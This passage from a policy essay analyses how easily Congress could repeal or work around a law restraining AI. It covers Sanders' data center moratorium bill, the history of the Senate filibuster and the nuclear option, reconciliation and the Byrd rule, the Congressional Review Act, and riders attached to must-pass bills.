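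Notice & Comment argues that Bumatay's position goes too far. Courts often demand unusually clear language from Congress before reading a statute in certain ways, and a requirement to cite an earlier law is no more burdensome. The requirement also makes legislators notice what they are changing. This argument is convincing as long as courts use the clause as a guide to meaning, as the Second Circuit did. If they used it to defeat a later law whose meaning was plain, the clause would restrict the Congress that passed that law, and Scalia's objection would apply.

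An AI licensing law could therefore benefit from such a clause. Suppose a later defense law required the Energy Department to help private companies train large models quickly. A court would probably conclude that the companies still needed licenses, and the clause would strengthen that conclusion. The clause would not help against a later law that plainly removed the licensing requirement.

### The data center moratorium

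On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which combines an express-reference clause with a list of conditions. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with certain high-powered or liquid-cooled equipment. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

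Under section 3(b), the ban would last until Congress had enacted one or more laws that ensured all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent job losses.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies.
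- Affected communities can reject a data center, and those that go ahead create union jobs.

One of these laws would also have to contain a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium." *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, states more strongly that the moratorium "shall not be lifted" until such legislation passes.

A later Congress could lift the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. It could pass a one-sentence bill: "Congress repeals section 3 of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act." The repeal would be valid even though it would not protect workers or lower electricity bills, because the list of conditions is part of the statute being repealed. Congress could also avoid naming the old act by providing that any person may build an AI data center regardless of any other law. After *Marcello* and *Dorsey*, a court would almost certainly give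 effect to that provision too.

A careful drafter repealing section 3 would probably also repeal section 4, which bans exports of AI computing hardware to countries without laws comparable to those listed in section 3(b). If Congress repealed only section 3, the export ban would remain but would refer to a list that no longer existed, and companies and officials would have to argue about what the ban meant.

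Section 3(b) sets the length of the ban but does not mention repeal or require a larger majority, so it is not really an entrenching clause. If S. 4214 became law, the filibuster and the veto would protect it from repeal far better than its own wording.

The termination clause could still matter indirectly. If Congress set up a system for approving AI products without mentioning the moratorium, a developer might claim that the conditions for ending it had been met and start building. The clause would defeat that claim. It would also stop a president from ending the moratorium by announcing that existing laws met the conditions, because only Congress could end it. A court would also be unlikely to find that a later law speeding up permits for energy-intensive industries had implicitly ended the moratorium.

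None of this would make a reluctant president enforce the ban. The bill lets the energy secretary issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but it sets no fine or criminal penalty for building illegally.

The list might also give companies that wanted to build a reason to negotiate over worker protections and product approval, since a law on those subjects would be the stated way to end the ban. Members who voted for a simple repeal would have to explain why they had abandoned the promise about electricity bills. These pressures might persuade a few senators to hold out for a better bargain.

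The pressure would be limited, though, because a simple repeal would need no more votes than a law meeting the conditions, and would require much less of the industry. Congress ignored the special route for ending the Medicare board once an ordinary bill was more convenient. The breadth of the conditions in S. 4214 could make a simple repeal more likely. Even a Congress that supported strict AI rules might find it impossible to ensure that no new data center worsened climate change or raised anyone's bills, and might repeal the moratorium instead. A single condition that Congress could clearly meet, such as having a licensing agency in operation, would be easier to defend.

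## Whether the 60-vote threshold will survive

An AI restraint that needs 41 senators to block its repeal relies on a rule the Senate made for itself. A majority can set that rule aside within a day, and both parties have done so for nominations, though neither has yet done so for ordinary bills. Democrats came within two votes of making an exception for one bill in 2022, and President Trump spent much of 2026 demanding that Republicans abolish the threshold.

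### How the Senate came to need 60 votes

The filibuster is not in the Constitution. Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that it developed after 1806, when the Senate dropped its procedure for ending debate by a simple majority. For more than a century afterward, the Senate had no way to force a vote while any senator still wanted to talk.

In March 1917 a small group of senators filibustered and defeated a bill to arm American merchant ships against German submarines. President Wilson publicly denounced them, and within days the Senate adopted its first cloture rule, Rule XXII, which let two thirds of the senators voting end debate. The Senate extended cloture to nominations in 1949, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cloture Attempts on Nominations*. That year it also raised the requirement to two thirds of all senators and barred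 cloture on proposals to change the rules, so a few determined opponents could block those proposals indefinitely.

Supporters of civil rights bills, which southern senators regularly filibustered, tried to get around this by arguing that each new Senate could adopt its own rules by majority vote, as the House does. Vice President Richard Nixon agreed in an advisory opinion in 1957. In 1959 the Senate adopted a compromise that again allowed cloture on rules changes, by two thirds of those voting, but also wrote into the rules that they continue from one Congress to the next.

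The present threshold came out of a similar fight. In February 1975 the Senate voted 51 to 42 to support the theory that a majority could end debate on its rules at the start of a new Congress. Leaders of both parties disliked that precedent, and in March the Senate reversed it and lowered the threshold for most business to three fifths of all senators. Senators adopted the 60-vote rule partly to avoid a more drastic change.

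The 1975 compromise kept the two-thirds requirement for ending debate on a change to the rules, which comes to 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. The change itself then needs only a majority. The two-thirds requirement protects the 60-vote threshold and, because it is also one of the Senate's rules, protects itself. It is a real-life version of R*, the clause that protected both the bicycle ban and itself.

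### How a majority gets around the rule

The Senate can change how a rule works without amending it. A senator who thinks the chamber is breaking a rule can raise a point of order, and the presiding officer rules on it with advice from the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. Any senator can appeal that ruling to the full Senate, which decides by majority vote, and the result becomes a precedent. As the Congressional Research Service's *Majority Cloture for Supreme Court Nominations* (2017) notes, the Senate is the final judge of what its rules mean, so it can adopt a reading that contradicts the text.

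Using this method to weaken the filibuster is known as the nuclear option. Democrats first used it on November 21, 2013, when Republicans were blocking several of President Obama's nominees to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Congressional Record (2013) gives the sequence:

1. The Senate agreed, by 57 to 43, to reconsider an earlier cloture vote on one of the nominees, Patricia Millett. Senators may not debate an appeal while a cloture vote is pending, so Republicans had no chance to filibuster the next steps.
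2. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, raised a point of order that cloture on nominations, except those to the Supreme Court, took only a majority.
3. The presiding officer ruled against him, since Rule XXII plainly required three fifths.
4. Reid appealed. Forty-eight senators voted to uphold the ruling and 52 voted to overturn it.
5. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, raised a point of order that nominations still needed three fifths. The presiding officer ruled that a majority was now enough. McConnell appealed and lost, 52 to 48.

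The Congressional Research Service's *Majority Cloture for Nominations* (2013) points out that the text of Rule XXII stayed the same. The rule still calls for three fifths, but the Senate reads it as requiring a simple majority for nominations.

A Senate majority could also lower the threshold for an AI bill. Suppose a bill to repeal a licensing law got only 53 votes for cloture. The majority leader could ask the Senate to reconsider the vote, claim that a simple majority was enough, and appeal when the presiding officer ruled otherwise. If 51 senators voted to overturn the ruling, the bill could move forward that day, and later bills would also need only a simple majority for cloture.

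### Each use so far

The table shows the main occasions on which a majority leader has tried this since 2013.

| Date | Proposed change | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2013 | Majority cloture for nominations other than to the Supreme Court | 52 | 48 |
| April 6, 2017 | Majority cloture for Supreme Court nominations | 52 | 48 |
| April 3, 2019 | Two hours of debate after cloture, down from 30, for district judges and most lower executive posts | 51 | 48 |
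| January 19, 2022 | A majority vote on one voting rights bill after debate | 48 | 52 |
| September 11, 2025 | A single vote on a group of lower executive nominees | 53 | 45 |

In 2017 Republicans confirmed Neil Gorsuch by extending to the Supreme Court the precedent they had condemned four years earlier. In 2019 they changed precedent twice more, once for judges and once for executive posts. By 2025 Democrats were using the remaining procedural steps to slow nearly all of Trump's nominees, and Republicans responded by letting the Senate consider nominees in groups. A week later the Senate confirmed 48 people in one vote.

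The 2022 attempt was the only one of the five that concerned legislation, and the only one that failed. Democrats had 50 seats and Vice President Harris's tie-breaking vote. Republicans had blocked a bill setting national standards for elections, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, proposed that the Senate vote on it by simple majority once opponents had finished speaking. Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, both Democrats at the time, voted with the Republicans against the proposal.

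Every successful change sped up nominations. Neither party loses much by this over time, because each expects to hold the presidency again and will then want its own nominees confirmed. Legislation is different because each party has existing laws it wants to keep, and a senator who votes for majority cloture on bills makes those laws easier to repeal.

### The argument that the cloture rule is unlawful

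In a 1997 article, Catherine Fisk and Erwin Chemerinsky argued that a majority of each new Senate should be free to rewrite the chamber's rules. Those rules carry over from one Senate to the next, and ending debate on a change to them takes a two-thirds vote. Fisk and Chemerinsky argued that senators who left office long ago had used this combination to bind their successors, which the orthodox rule about statutes says no legislature may do. They did not claim that the Constitution forbids filibusters.

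The usual reply to the complaint about binding successors is that the Senate is a continuing body, so there is never a new Senate. This explains why the Senate doesn't readopt its rules every two years, but it is a weak reply to the complaint because statutes also carry over, and a later majority can still repeal them.

Point of Order, a blog that rejects the entrenchment argument, has a better reply, which is that courts have applied the ban on entrenchment only to statutes and have let each chamber set its own rules. The blog also disputes the claim, in a letter supporting a rules change, that scholars overwhelmingly agree that each new Senate may choose its rules by majority vote. It lists a former Senate parliamentarian among the dissenters and says that only the 1997 article attributes any special authority to a new Senate.

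That last point raises a difficulty, because if one majority cannot bind another, the principle should protect a majority in November as much as one in January. Reid's maneuver took place ten months into a Congress and did not depend on the date.

A court had a chance to consider these arguments in *Common Cause v. Biden*. In 2010 the House passed a bill to give legal status to many immigrants who had come to the United States as children. It got 55 votes for cloture in the Senate, five too few. Common Cause, an advocacy group, sued in 2012 with four House members and three people whom the bill would have helped. They argued that the Constitution lists the decisions that need more than a majority, and that passing a bill is not among them.

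Judge Emmet Sullivan dismissed the case that December. Point of Order recounts that he found nothing in the Constitution expressly limiting the Senate's power to decide how debate ends. He also held that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that courts should leave the question to the Senate.

In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal on a narrower ground. The plaintiffs had sued Vice President Biden, as the Senate's presiding officer, and three Senate employees. The court said the Senate itself had caused any injury, but the plaintiffs had not sued the Senate because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative acts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so no appeals court has decided whether the cloture rule is lawful.

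If the challengers had won and a court had struck down the two-thirds requirement, the 60-vote threshold would still have remained until a majority of senators voted to change it, which senators have shown since 2013 that they can already do. Fisk and Chemerinsky's complaint is strongest against the rule as written. In practice the rule does not bind a determined majority, so it cannot offer an AI law any firm guarantee. If a majority abolished the threshold, its defenders would be as unlikely as the challengers to win in court.

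### Republicans keep the rule in 2026

Trump wanted the SAVE America Act, which would have made people show proof of citizenship when registering to vote and photo identification when voting. The House passed a version in February 2026 with almost no Democratic support, and Trump said he would sign no other legislation until the bill passed. Some Republican senators proposed abolishing the filibuster for the bill, or getting around it by making Democrats hold the floor and talk. The Senate rejected the measure as an amendment to another bill on June 4 (Parks, 2026, *Republicans' sweeping election overhaul fails in the Senate*).

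Republicans held 53 seats, and Vice President Vance could break a tie, so they could have lost three votes and still used the nuclear option. John Thune, their leader, repeatedly said he lacked the votes. In July the White House called in Republican senators to press them. *John Thune Isn't Bowing to Trump's Pressure* (Elliott, 2026) cites a senior Republican aide who said that 15 of the 20 senators who took these meetings refused outright. Trump then demanded that the Senate stay in Washington through August until it passed the SAVE America Act. An overnight standoff ended without passage, which put off the fight until September (AP, *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act*, 2026). The threshold was still in place when Republicans lost their majority in November.

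Public statements had understated Republican opposition to abolishing the filibuster. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota complained that 25 or 30 of his Republican colleagues also wanted to keep it but would not say so, which made it look as though only four or five opposed Trump on the issue. If he was right, more than half of the Republican senators were against abolition. John Curtis of Utah warned in writing that the next majority would destroy the agenda of a party that ended the filibuster. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) quotes both men.

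This is good evidence that the threshold can withstand pressure from a president. Trump had defeated Republican senators in primaries that year, including John Cornyn of Texas, and most of the conference still refused him. But the Republicans expected to lose seats in November, so they had more reason than usual to think about being in the minority. A party that had just won a large victory might be less willing to keep the threshold.

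### The Democrats' 56 seats

On December 1, 2026, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, called the filibuster anti-democratic and wanted to abolish it, but would have left the timing to his colleagues. Schumer has refused to commit to a position on the filibuster since the election. According to Mesa, six current or incoming senators publicly backed Van Hollen, including Bernie Sanders, the sponsor of the data center moratorium.

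The Democrats will need 51 of their 56 votes to use the nuclear option, because Vice President Vance would break a tie for the Republicans. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists four members of the caucus who publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster: John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, Jacky Rosen of Nevada, Mark Warner of Virginia and Angus King of Maine. If all four voted no, the Democrats could lose only one more vote.

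Fetterman seems firmly opposed to ending the filibuster for now. He campaigned in 2022 to abolish it but told Fox News on December 2 that he would vote against any attempt to do so (Matthews, 2026, *Fetterman backs Republican causes*). Andy Kim of New Jersey has called a rules change a double-edged sword and wants to try other routes first. James Talarico, the incoming senator from Texas, calls the filibuster a "Jim Crow relic" and wants to end it (Mathis, 2026, *Are Democrats ready to kill the filibuster?*).

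Many Democratic senators have said little about whether they would abolish the filibuster. Gregory Wawro, a political scientist at Columbia University who has written a book on the filibuster, warned in Greene (2026), *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, against assuming that all the Democrats would vote together. The Republican experience suggests that some of the undeclared senators oppose abolition. Abolition in 2027 would need the support of nearly all of them, which is unlikely while the party has so little to gain from it.

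### Smaller changes

Opponents of abolition may accept a narrower change. Warner, King and Rosen all voted in January 2022 for Schumer's exception for the voting rights bill. Independent Voter News thinks limited reforms have broader support than abolition, and three are under discussion.

One possible reform is a talking filibuster, which would make opponents of a bill hold the floor and speak instead of just withholding their votes for cloture. Under most versions, a simple majority could pass the bill once the opponents could no longer hold the floor. The survival of a law restraining AI would then depend on how long its defenders were willing to keep speaking, so a small, committed group might protect it better than a larger group that cared less. Forty-one senators who mildly preferred to keep a licensing law might give up after a few days, while twenty who thought repeal could lead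 to a catastrophe might hold out for weeks.

The Senate could also create a carve-out, an exception to the 60-vote threshold for one category of legislation, such as voting rights. Supporters of an AI restraint could ask for one too, but an exception that helped only them would be hard to write. If the precedent covered "legislation on the safety of advanced AI", a later majority could use it to pass a repeal with 51 votes. Even a narrower precedent would last only until another majority reinterpreted it.

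The most detailed plan comes from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican who retires in January. According to their October announcement, *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to "Save the Senate"* (Krakoff, 2026), the plan would keep the cloture vote before final passage but drop it for nominations, amendments and motions to take up a bill. Debate after cloture would fall from 30 hours to 12. Bipartisan bills that had cleared a committee could pass quickly with the support of two thirds of the Senate, and some could use a separate fast track requiring only a simple majority.

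For an existing AI law, the shorter debates would matter less than the simple-majority track. Forty-one senators could still block an ordinary repeal bill, though the majority would spend less time trying to pass it, but they could not block a bill on the simple-majority track. Whether an AI repeal qualified for that track would depend on how the rules defined a bipartisan bill, and members of both parties might well join to loosen an AI law. The same track could also help Congress pass a restraint in the first place, or update one that had become outdated.

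Merkley and Daines want to adopt their plan by the regular procedure, which requires 67 votes, and they hope for a vote before Daines leaves the Senate. Roll Call's *'Save the Senate'?* (2026) called the plan unlikely to succeed anytime soon. But Van Hollen has urged Democrats to support it, and a later majority could adopt parts of it with 51 votes by setting a precedent.

### What the veto leaves to gain before 2029

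President Trump's veto removes most of the incentive to abolish the threshold before January 2029. An AI restraint with the 67 Senate votes needed to override him would already have the 60 needed for cloture, so the filibuster would not block it.

Abolishing the threshold could still help pass a bill that Trump was willing to accept. In 2026 he let a bipartisan housing bill become law without his signature, and he has said he would work with Democrats to cap credit card interest at 10 percent. *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?* (Dorf 2026) mentions both as signs that some Democratic bills might escape a veto. If Trump tolerated a modest AI testing law, Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass it under the present rule and none under majority cloture.

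That gain is small compared with what supporters of a restraint could lose. Suppose Democrats ended the filibuster in 2027 and passed the testing law with 52 votes. If Republicans won the presidency and narrow majorities in both chambers in 2028, they could repeal it in early 2029 with 51 senators. If the threshold had stayed, the law would have needed votes from at least four Republicans to pass, but the Democrats still in the Senate could probably have blocked its repeal. In Krehbiel's model, too, hardly any law is safe under presidents of both parties without the filibuster.

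Mesa expects the question to become pressing only after the 2028 election. The threshold is most likely to be abolished if Democrats then hold the presidency and both chambers, because abolition would let them enact a large program for the first time since 2022, with no risk of a veto.

### Fear of the next majority

Senators give several reasons for keeping the rule. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, says it promotes agreement between the parties. Others value the influence it gives individual members, or don't want the Senate to become a smaller House. Curtis's reason seems to be the one that influences votes. Fetterman makes the same argument from the other side, and wrote in 2026 that without the filibuster Trump could have gotten any law he wanted.

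But fear of the next majority restrains a party only if that majority would otherwise leave the rule alone. If Republicans were certain that Democrats would abolish the threshold as soon as they could, keeping it would block the Republicans' own program and protect nothing. Trump made this argument in July, predicting that Democrats would abolish the threshold "on day one." Each party's promises to keep the rule therefore give the other a reason to keep it, but such promises have been unreliable.

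Senators tend to support the filibuster less when their party holds the majority. In 2017, 61 senators from both parties signed a letter asking McConnell to preserve the filibuster for legislation. Apart from Manchin, every Democrat who had signed and was still in the Senate in 2022 voted for Schumer's exception. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who also signed, led the campaign to abolish the filibuster in 2026. Cornyn changed his mind about the filibuster in March 2026, when he was facing a primary challenger. Fetterman, however, has lately shown that some senators will defend it even when it hurts their own party.

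Sarah Binder of Brookings thought a few years ago that the end of the legislative filibuster might be only a matter of time. She pointed out that the Senate has never restored the 60-vote threshold for nominations. Phillips (2026), in *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*, repeats her remark that it's "hard to put the toothpaste back in the tube." Because abolition would be hard to reverse, opponents need to win only once, and the threshold's odds of lasting fall with each majority that might want to end it. If each new period of one-party control carried a one-in-four chance of abolition, the rule would have about a 42 percent chance of surviving three of them.

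One party has controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress three times since 2017. The legislative filibuster has survived all three, even though each time the president wanted to weaken or abolish it. But none of those majorities had more than 53 senators, so a handful of holdouts was enough to save it. Democrats could enter 2029 with a larger majority, and Manchin and Sinema, whose votes saved the filibuster in 2022, have both left the Senate. Fetterman may be gone by then too, since he is up for re-election in 2028 and already has a primary challenger.

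The threshold will therefore probably last until January 2029, and its prospects after that depend heavily on who wins in 2028 and by how much. The Republicans' private opposition in 2026 suggests that they would be slower than Democrats to abolish it. But if a Democratic majority ended the filibuster in 2029 to pass its own laws, the next Republican majority could repeal an AI restraint with 51 votes, even though the Democrats themselves would probably not want to repeal it.

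## Which repeals need only a simple majority

Even if the Senate keeps its 60-vote threshold, a simple majority could undo some parts of an AI law. The threshold does not apply to budget bills that go through a procedure called reconciliation, or to resolutions that cancel recent agency rules. Opponents can also put a repeal into an annual spending or defense bill. Such a bill still needs 60 votes for cloture, but few senators want to be blamed for blocking it.

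### How reconciliation works

Congress created reconciliation in 1974 to bring tax and spending laws into line with its own budget plan. A repeal would go through these steps:

1. The House and Senate adopt the same budget resolution, a plan that does not go to the president. A simple majority in each chamber is enough.
2. The resolution instructs certain committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by a set amount. It can't dictate which policies they change. A committee that gets no instruction can't contribute to the bill.
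3. Each committee writes its part, and the budget committees combine the parts without altering their substance.
4. The Senate debates the bill for at most 20 hours, then votes on any remaining amendments, often through the night.
5. Once both chambers have passed the same text by simple majority, the president signs or vetoes it.

Congress enacted 24 of the 29 reconciliation bills it considered between 1980 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026). The enacted bills took an average of 148 days from budget resolution to enactment, and the quickest took 28.

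Reconciliation avoids the filibuster but not the veto, so a party normally needs the House, the Senate and a willing president. With Democrats controlling both chambers from January 2027, Republicans could not use it on their own against an AI restraint before 2029. A party that has all three can still struggle to agree. In August 2026 Senate Republicans put off the budget resolution for another reconciliation package, as Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026) reports. In mid-November Thune still did not know whether he had the votes for a party-line defense package, according to CBS News.

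### The Byrd rule

Early reconciliation bills filled up with unrelated provisions. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia counted 122 of them in a single bill, and the Senate adopted his proposal to limit them by 96 to 0. Under the Byrd rule, a provision does not belong in a reconciliation bill if any of these is true:

- It changes neither spending nor revenue, nor the terms on which the government spends or collects money.
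- It raises spending or cuts revenue when the committee has missed its target.
- It falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it.
- Its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to the rest of what it does.
- It would increase the deficit in years after those the bill covers.
- It changes Social Security.

Any senator can object to a provision on these grounds. If the presiding officer agrees, the Senate removes the provision and keeps the rest of the bill. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. By 2022 the Senate had upheld 73 of 83 objections, at least in part, and rejected 60 of 69 attempts to waive the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022).

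The "merely incidental" test matters most for an AI law. Almost any regulation costs the government money or raises some, so someone must judge whether the money is a provision's purpose or a side effect. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian decides, a post Elizabeth MacDonough has held since 2012. She reviews the text with both parties' staff before it reaches the floor, and committees usually rewrite or drop the provisions she objects to. Because this happens in private, there are few formal precedents, and outsiders have to infer her reasoning from what she allowed.

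Senators can ignore the Senate parliamentarian's advice. In June 2026 President Trump demanded that Thune fire her after she advised against $1 billion in Secret Service money connected to a planned White House ballroom. Thune defended her, saying that Republicans "lose a few" and "win a few," according to Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026).

The majority could get around the parliamentarian without firing her, because the presiding officer makes the formal ruling. Overturning a ruling under the Byrd rule takes 60 votes, so if a vice president ruled, against her advice, that an AI repeal belonged in a reconciliation bill, opponents would need 60 votes to remove it. The majority also controls the Senate Budget Committee, which decides how much a provision costs for the purposes of the rule. So whether the Byrd rule blocks a repeal depends,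 as with the filibuster, on how willing the majority is to circumvent it.

### Health care in 2017 and clean energy in 2025

Senate Republicans first passed a repeal of major parts of the Affordable Care Act in December 2015, using reconciliation, by 52 votes to 47. President Obama vetoed the bill the next month, as expected.

In 2017 Republicans had 52 senators and a president who would sign a repeal of the Affordable Care Act. On July 26 a bill very similar to their 2015 repeal got only 45 votes, because six Republicans who had voted for the 2015 version opposed this one now that it could become law. Two days later the Senate rejected a much smaller repeal, 49 to 51, with Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain voting with the Democrats. That bill would have ended the penalty for people without health insurance and suspended the one for large employers. The Congressional Budget Office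 estimated that it would leave 16 million more people uninsured by 2026.

The procedure was the same in both years, so it can't explain why the votes changed. They more likely changed because millions of people now stood to lose coverage, and hospitals, patient groups and some Republican governors were fighting for them.

That December, Republicans cut the penalty for individuals to zero in their tax law, which also passed through reconciliation. Collins and Murkowski both voted for it. Few people would defend a penalty, and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that removing it would save $338 billion over ten years because fewer people would take subsidized insurance. The savings helped pay for the tax cuts. The statute still required people to have insurance, but they no longer faced a penalty for going without it.

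The clean-energy tax credits began in 2022 with the Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats had passed through reconciliation without a single Republican vote. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to cut them back:

- The credit for buying an electric car ended on September 30, 2025.
- The credit for home solar panels ended with the year.
- New wind and solar farms had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or be running by the end of 2027. Under the 2022 law they could have qualified into the 2030s.

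Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power and batteries lasted longer, and Republican senators from states with large wind industries helped remove a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects. But supporters saved much less than one might have expected, given the credits' backing among House Republicans and the factories being built in Republican districts.

In July 2017, three Republican senators voted no, leaving 49 votes in favor. In July 2025, three Republicans again voted no, but the party held one more seat, which left 50 votes, and Vice President Vance broke the tie. A difference of one seat is weak evidence about the relative strength of patients and solar companies, especially since the 2025 dissenters mostly objected to other things in the bill, such as Medicaid cuts and new debt.

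Neither repeal could have won 60 votes, so each had a chance only if Senate procedure let it pass with a simple majority. Supporters then mattered, but so did the rest of the bill. The insurance penalty survived a vote on a health care bill and was later repealed in a tax bill. A Republican senator who would vote against repealing an AI restraint on its own might not defeat a tax bill to save it.

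### The moratorium on state AI laws

The 2025 bill also contained the only major attempt so far to make AI policy through reconciliation. The version the House passed in May would have barred states and cities from regulating AI for ten years. A flat ban like this has no real effect on the federal budget, so it would probably have failed the Byrd rule.

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium on state AI regulation as a condition on federal money. His text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to an existing broadband program, and only states that paused their AI regulations could receive it (Roll Call, *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*, 2025). This relied on the Byrd rule's first test, which allows changes in the terms on which the government spends. MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, cleared the provision on June 21 (Broadband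 Breakfast, *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium*, 2025).

A few days later, the Senate parliamentarian reopened her review. It was unclear whether a state that regulated AI would lose its share of only the new $500 million or of the program's whole $42 billion, most of which Congress had provided in 2021 (Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025)). Reason reported that she accepted the provision again after the committee specified that the condition did not cover all $42 billion.

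Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, thought the wording still applied to the older money. The second problem they found was that the text barred participating states from enforcing their AI laws, which would probably let an AI company use the moratorium as a defense if a state sued it. They argued that, unlike a promise by the state, a legal right for a company that has no part in the grant is not a genuine condition of it. They suggested making loss of the new money the only penalty.

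The moratorium never got a formal ruling on either point because it lost support first. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted laws on children's online safety and people's images and likenesses. She abandoned the deal in less than a day, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1.

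That vote makes the opposition look larger than it was. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) notes that Cruz had already given up and proposed accepting Blackburn's amendment without a recorded vote. Many senators who liked the moratorium therefore had no reason to defend it. But after state officials and governors of both parties had campaigned against it for weeks, the moratorium clearly lacked even the 50 senators it needed alongside the vice president.

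A later majority could still use Cruz's method against an AI restraint. Suppose Congress had authorized state attorneys general to sue developers who broke the law. The later majority could offer states new AI grants on condition that they file no such suits. If the condition covered only the new money, MacDonough's treatment of the moratorium suggests that the condition would survive the Byrd rule. States that cared more about enforcement could turn the grants down.

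### Canceling recent agency rules

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new agency rule without a filibuster. The agency must send each rule to Congress, and members then have roughly 60 days in session to act on it. Thirty senators can force a resolution of disapproval out of committee. Debate on the resolution lasts at most ten hours, and a simple majority passes it. The president can veto the resolution.

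Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own administration's rules, so the act matters mostly after a change of party. If Congress adjourns before the 60 days end, the next session gets a new period. A new president can therefore help cancel rules that the old one issued in his last months, often as far back as the previous summer. Congress had canceled only one rule under the act before 2017, but Trump and a Republican Congress canceled 16 in 2017 and 2018.

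After Congress cancels a rule, the agency can't issue one that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it. Fifty-one senators can remove a rule that might take 60 to restore.

In 2025 Republicans extended the Congressional Review Act to California's vehicle-emissions waivers, which most people had not considered rules. California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency to set stricter standards than the federal government's. Under Biden the agency had granted waivers for heavy trucks and for a requirement that all new cars sold in the state produce no emissions by 2035. Trump's agency sent these waivers to Congress as if they were rules. The Government Accountability Office concluded that they were not, and the parliamentarian agreed.

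Senate Republicans voted in May to establish that the resolutions qualified for the fast track anyway, and then canceled the waiver for cars by 51 to 44. Trump signed that resolution and two more in June, and California sued. The 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills remained, but the majority had shown that it could widen an existing exception by deciding for itself what counted as a rule.

### Repeals inside bills that Congress has to pass

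Congress must pass spending bills every year to keep the government open, and it has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than six decades. Lawmakers often add provisions to these bills that would struggle to pass alone. Most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has been in defense bills, as Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Congress also used a defense bill to repeal the ban on developing small nuclear weapons.

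A 1975 law restricted exports of American crude oil for forty years. In 2015 the Obama administration threatened to veto a standalone bill to repeal the restriction, but that December Obama signed a large spending bill that contained the repeal. In exchange, Democrats got five more years of tax credits for wind and solar power. The restriction's defenders could bargain for this because the filibuster and the veto gave them ways to block repeal. Senators who supported an AI restraint might similarly accept its repeal in return for something they wanted more.

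A law's defenders can refuse to pass a must-pass bill that carries its repeal. Federal law had prohibited oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge since 1980 unless Congress authorized it. In December 2005, during the Iraq war, supporters of drilling attached an authorization to a defense spending bill. They got only 56 of the 60 votes needed for cloture, and the Senate removed the provision and passed the rest. Republican leaders faced similar resistance in December 2025, when technology companies wanted the defense bill to block state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

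A spending bill can also suspend enforcement of a law without repealing it. Marijuana is illegal under federal law, but since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with states' medical marijuana programs. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the department could not prosecute people who fully complied with those states' laws. One sentence in a spending bill could likewise stop prosecutions under an AI ban. It would expire within a year or so, but Congress could keep renewing it, and the renewals would attract less attention each time.

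### Testing an AI law part by part

Suppose Congress makes it a crime to train a model above a certain size without a license. The same law sets civil fines for breaking license terms, charges developers a fee, gives a regulator a fixed sum each year and lets it write rules for testing.

The 2025 reconciliation bill is the best guide to which of these parts 51 senators could remove, because Republicans often lost one version of a proposal and passed a narrower one.

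| Subject | Needed 60 votes | Passed by simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Gun silencers | Ending federal regulation of them under a 1934 law | Cutting the $200 tax to zero |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Cutting its funding cap to zero | Cutting the cap by almost half |
| Cars | Repealing emissions standards | Cutting the maximum fuel-economy fine to zero |
| Environmental reviews | Preventing some lawsuits over them | Charging a fee for faster reviews |

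The criminal ban would be the best protected. Repealing it would have little direct effect on the budget, and MacDonough has objected to changes of this kind even when they involved some money. One 2025 proposal would have raised the maximum fine for illegally disclosing taxpayer information from $5,000 to $250,000 and doubled the maximum prison term to ten years. It needed 60 votes, according to *More Provisions Violate Byrd Rule* (2025), a list published by the Senate Budget Committee's Democrats.

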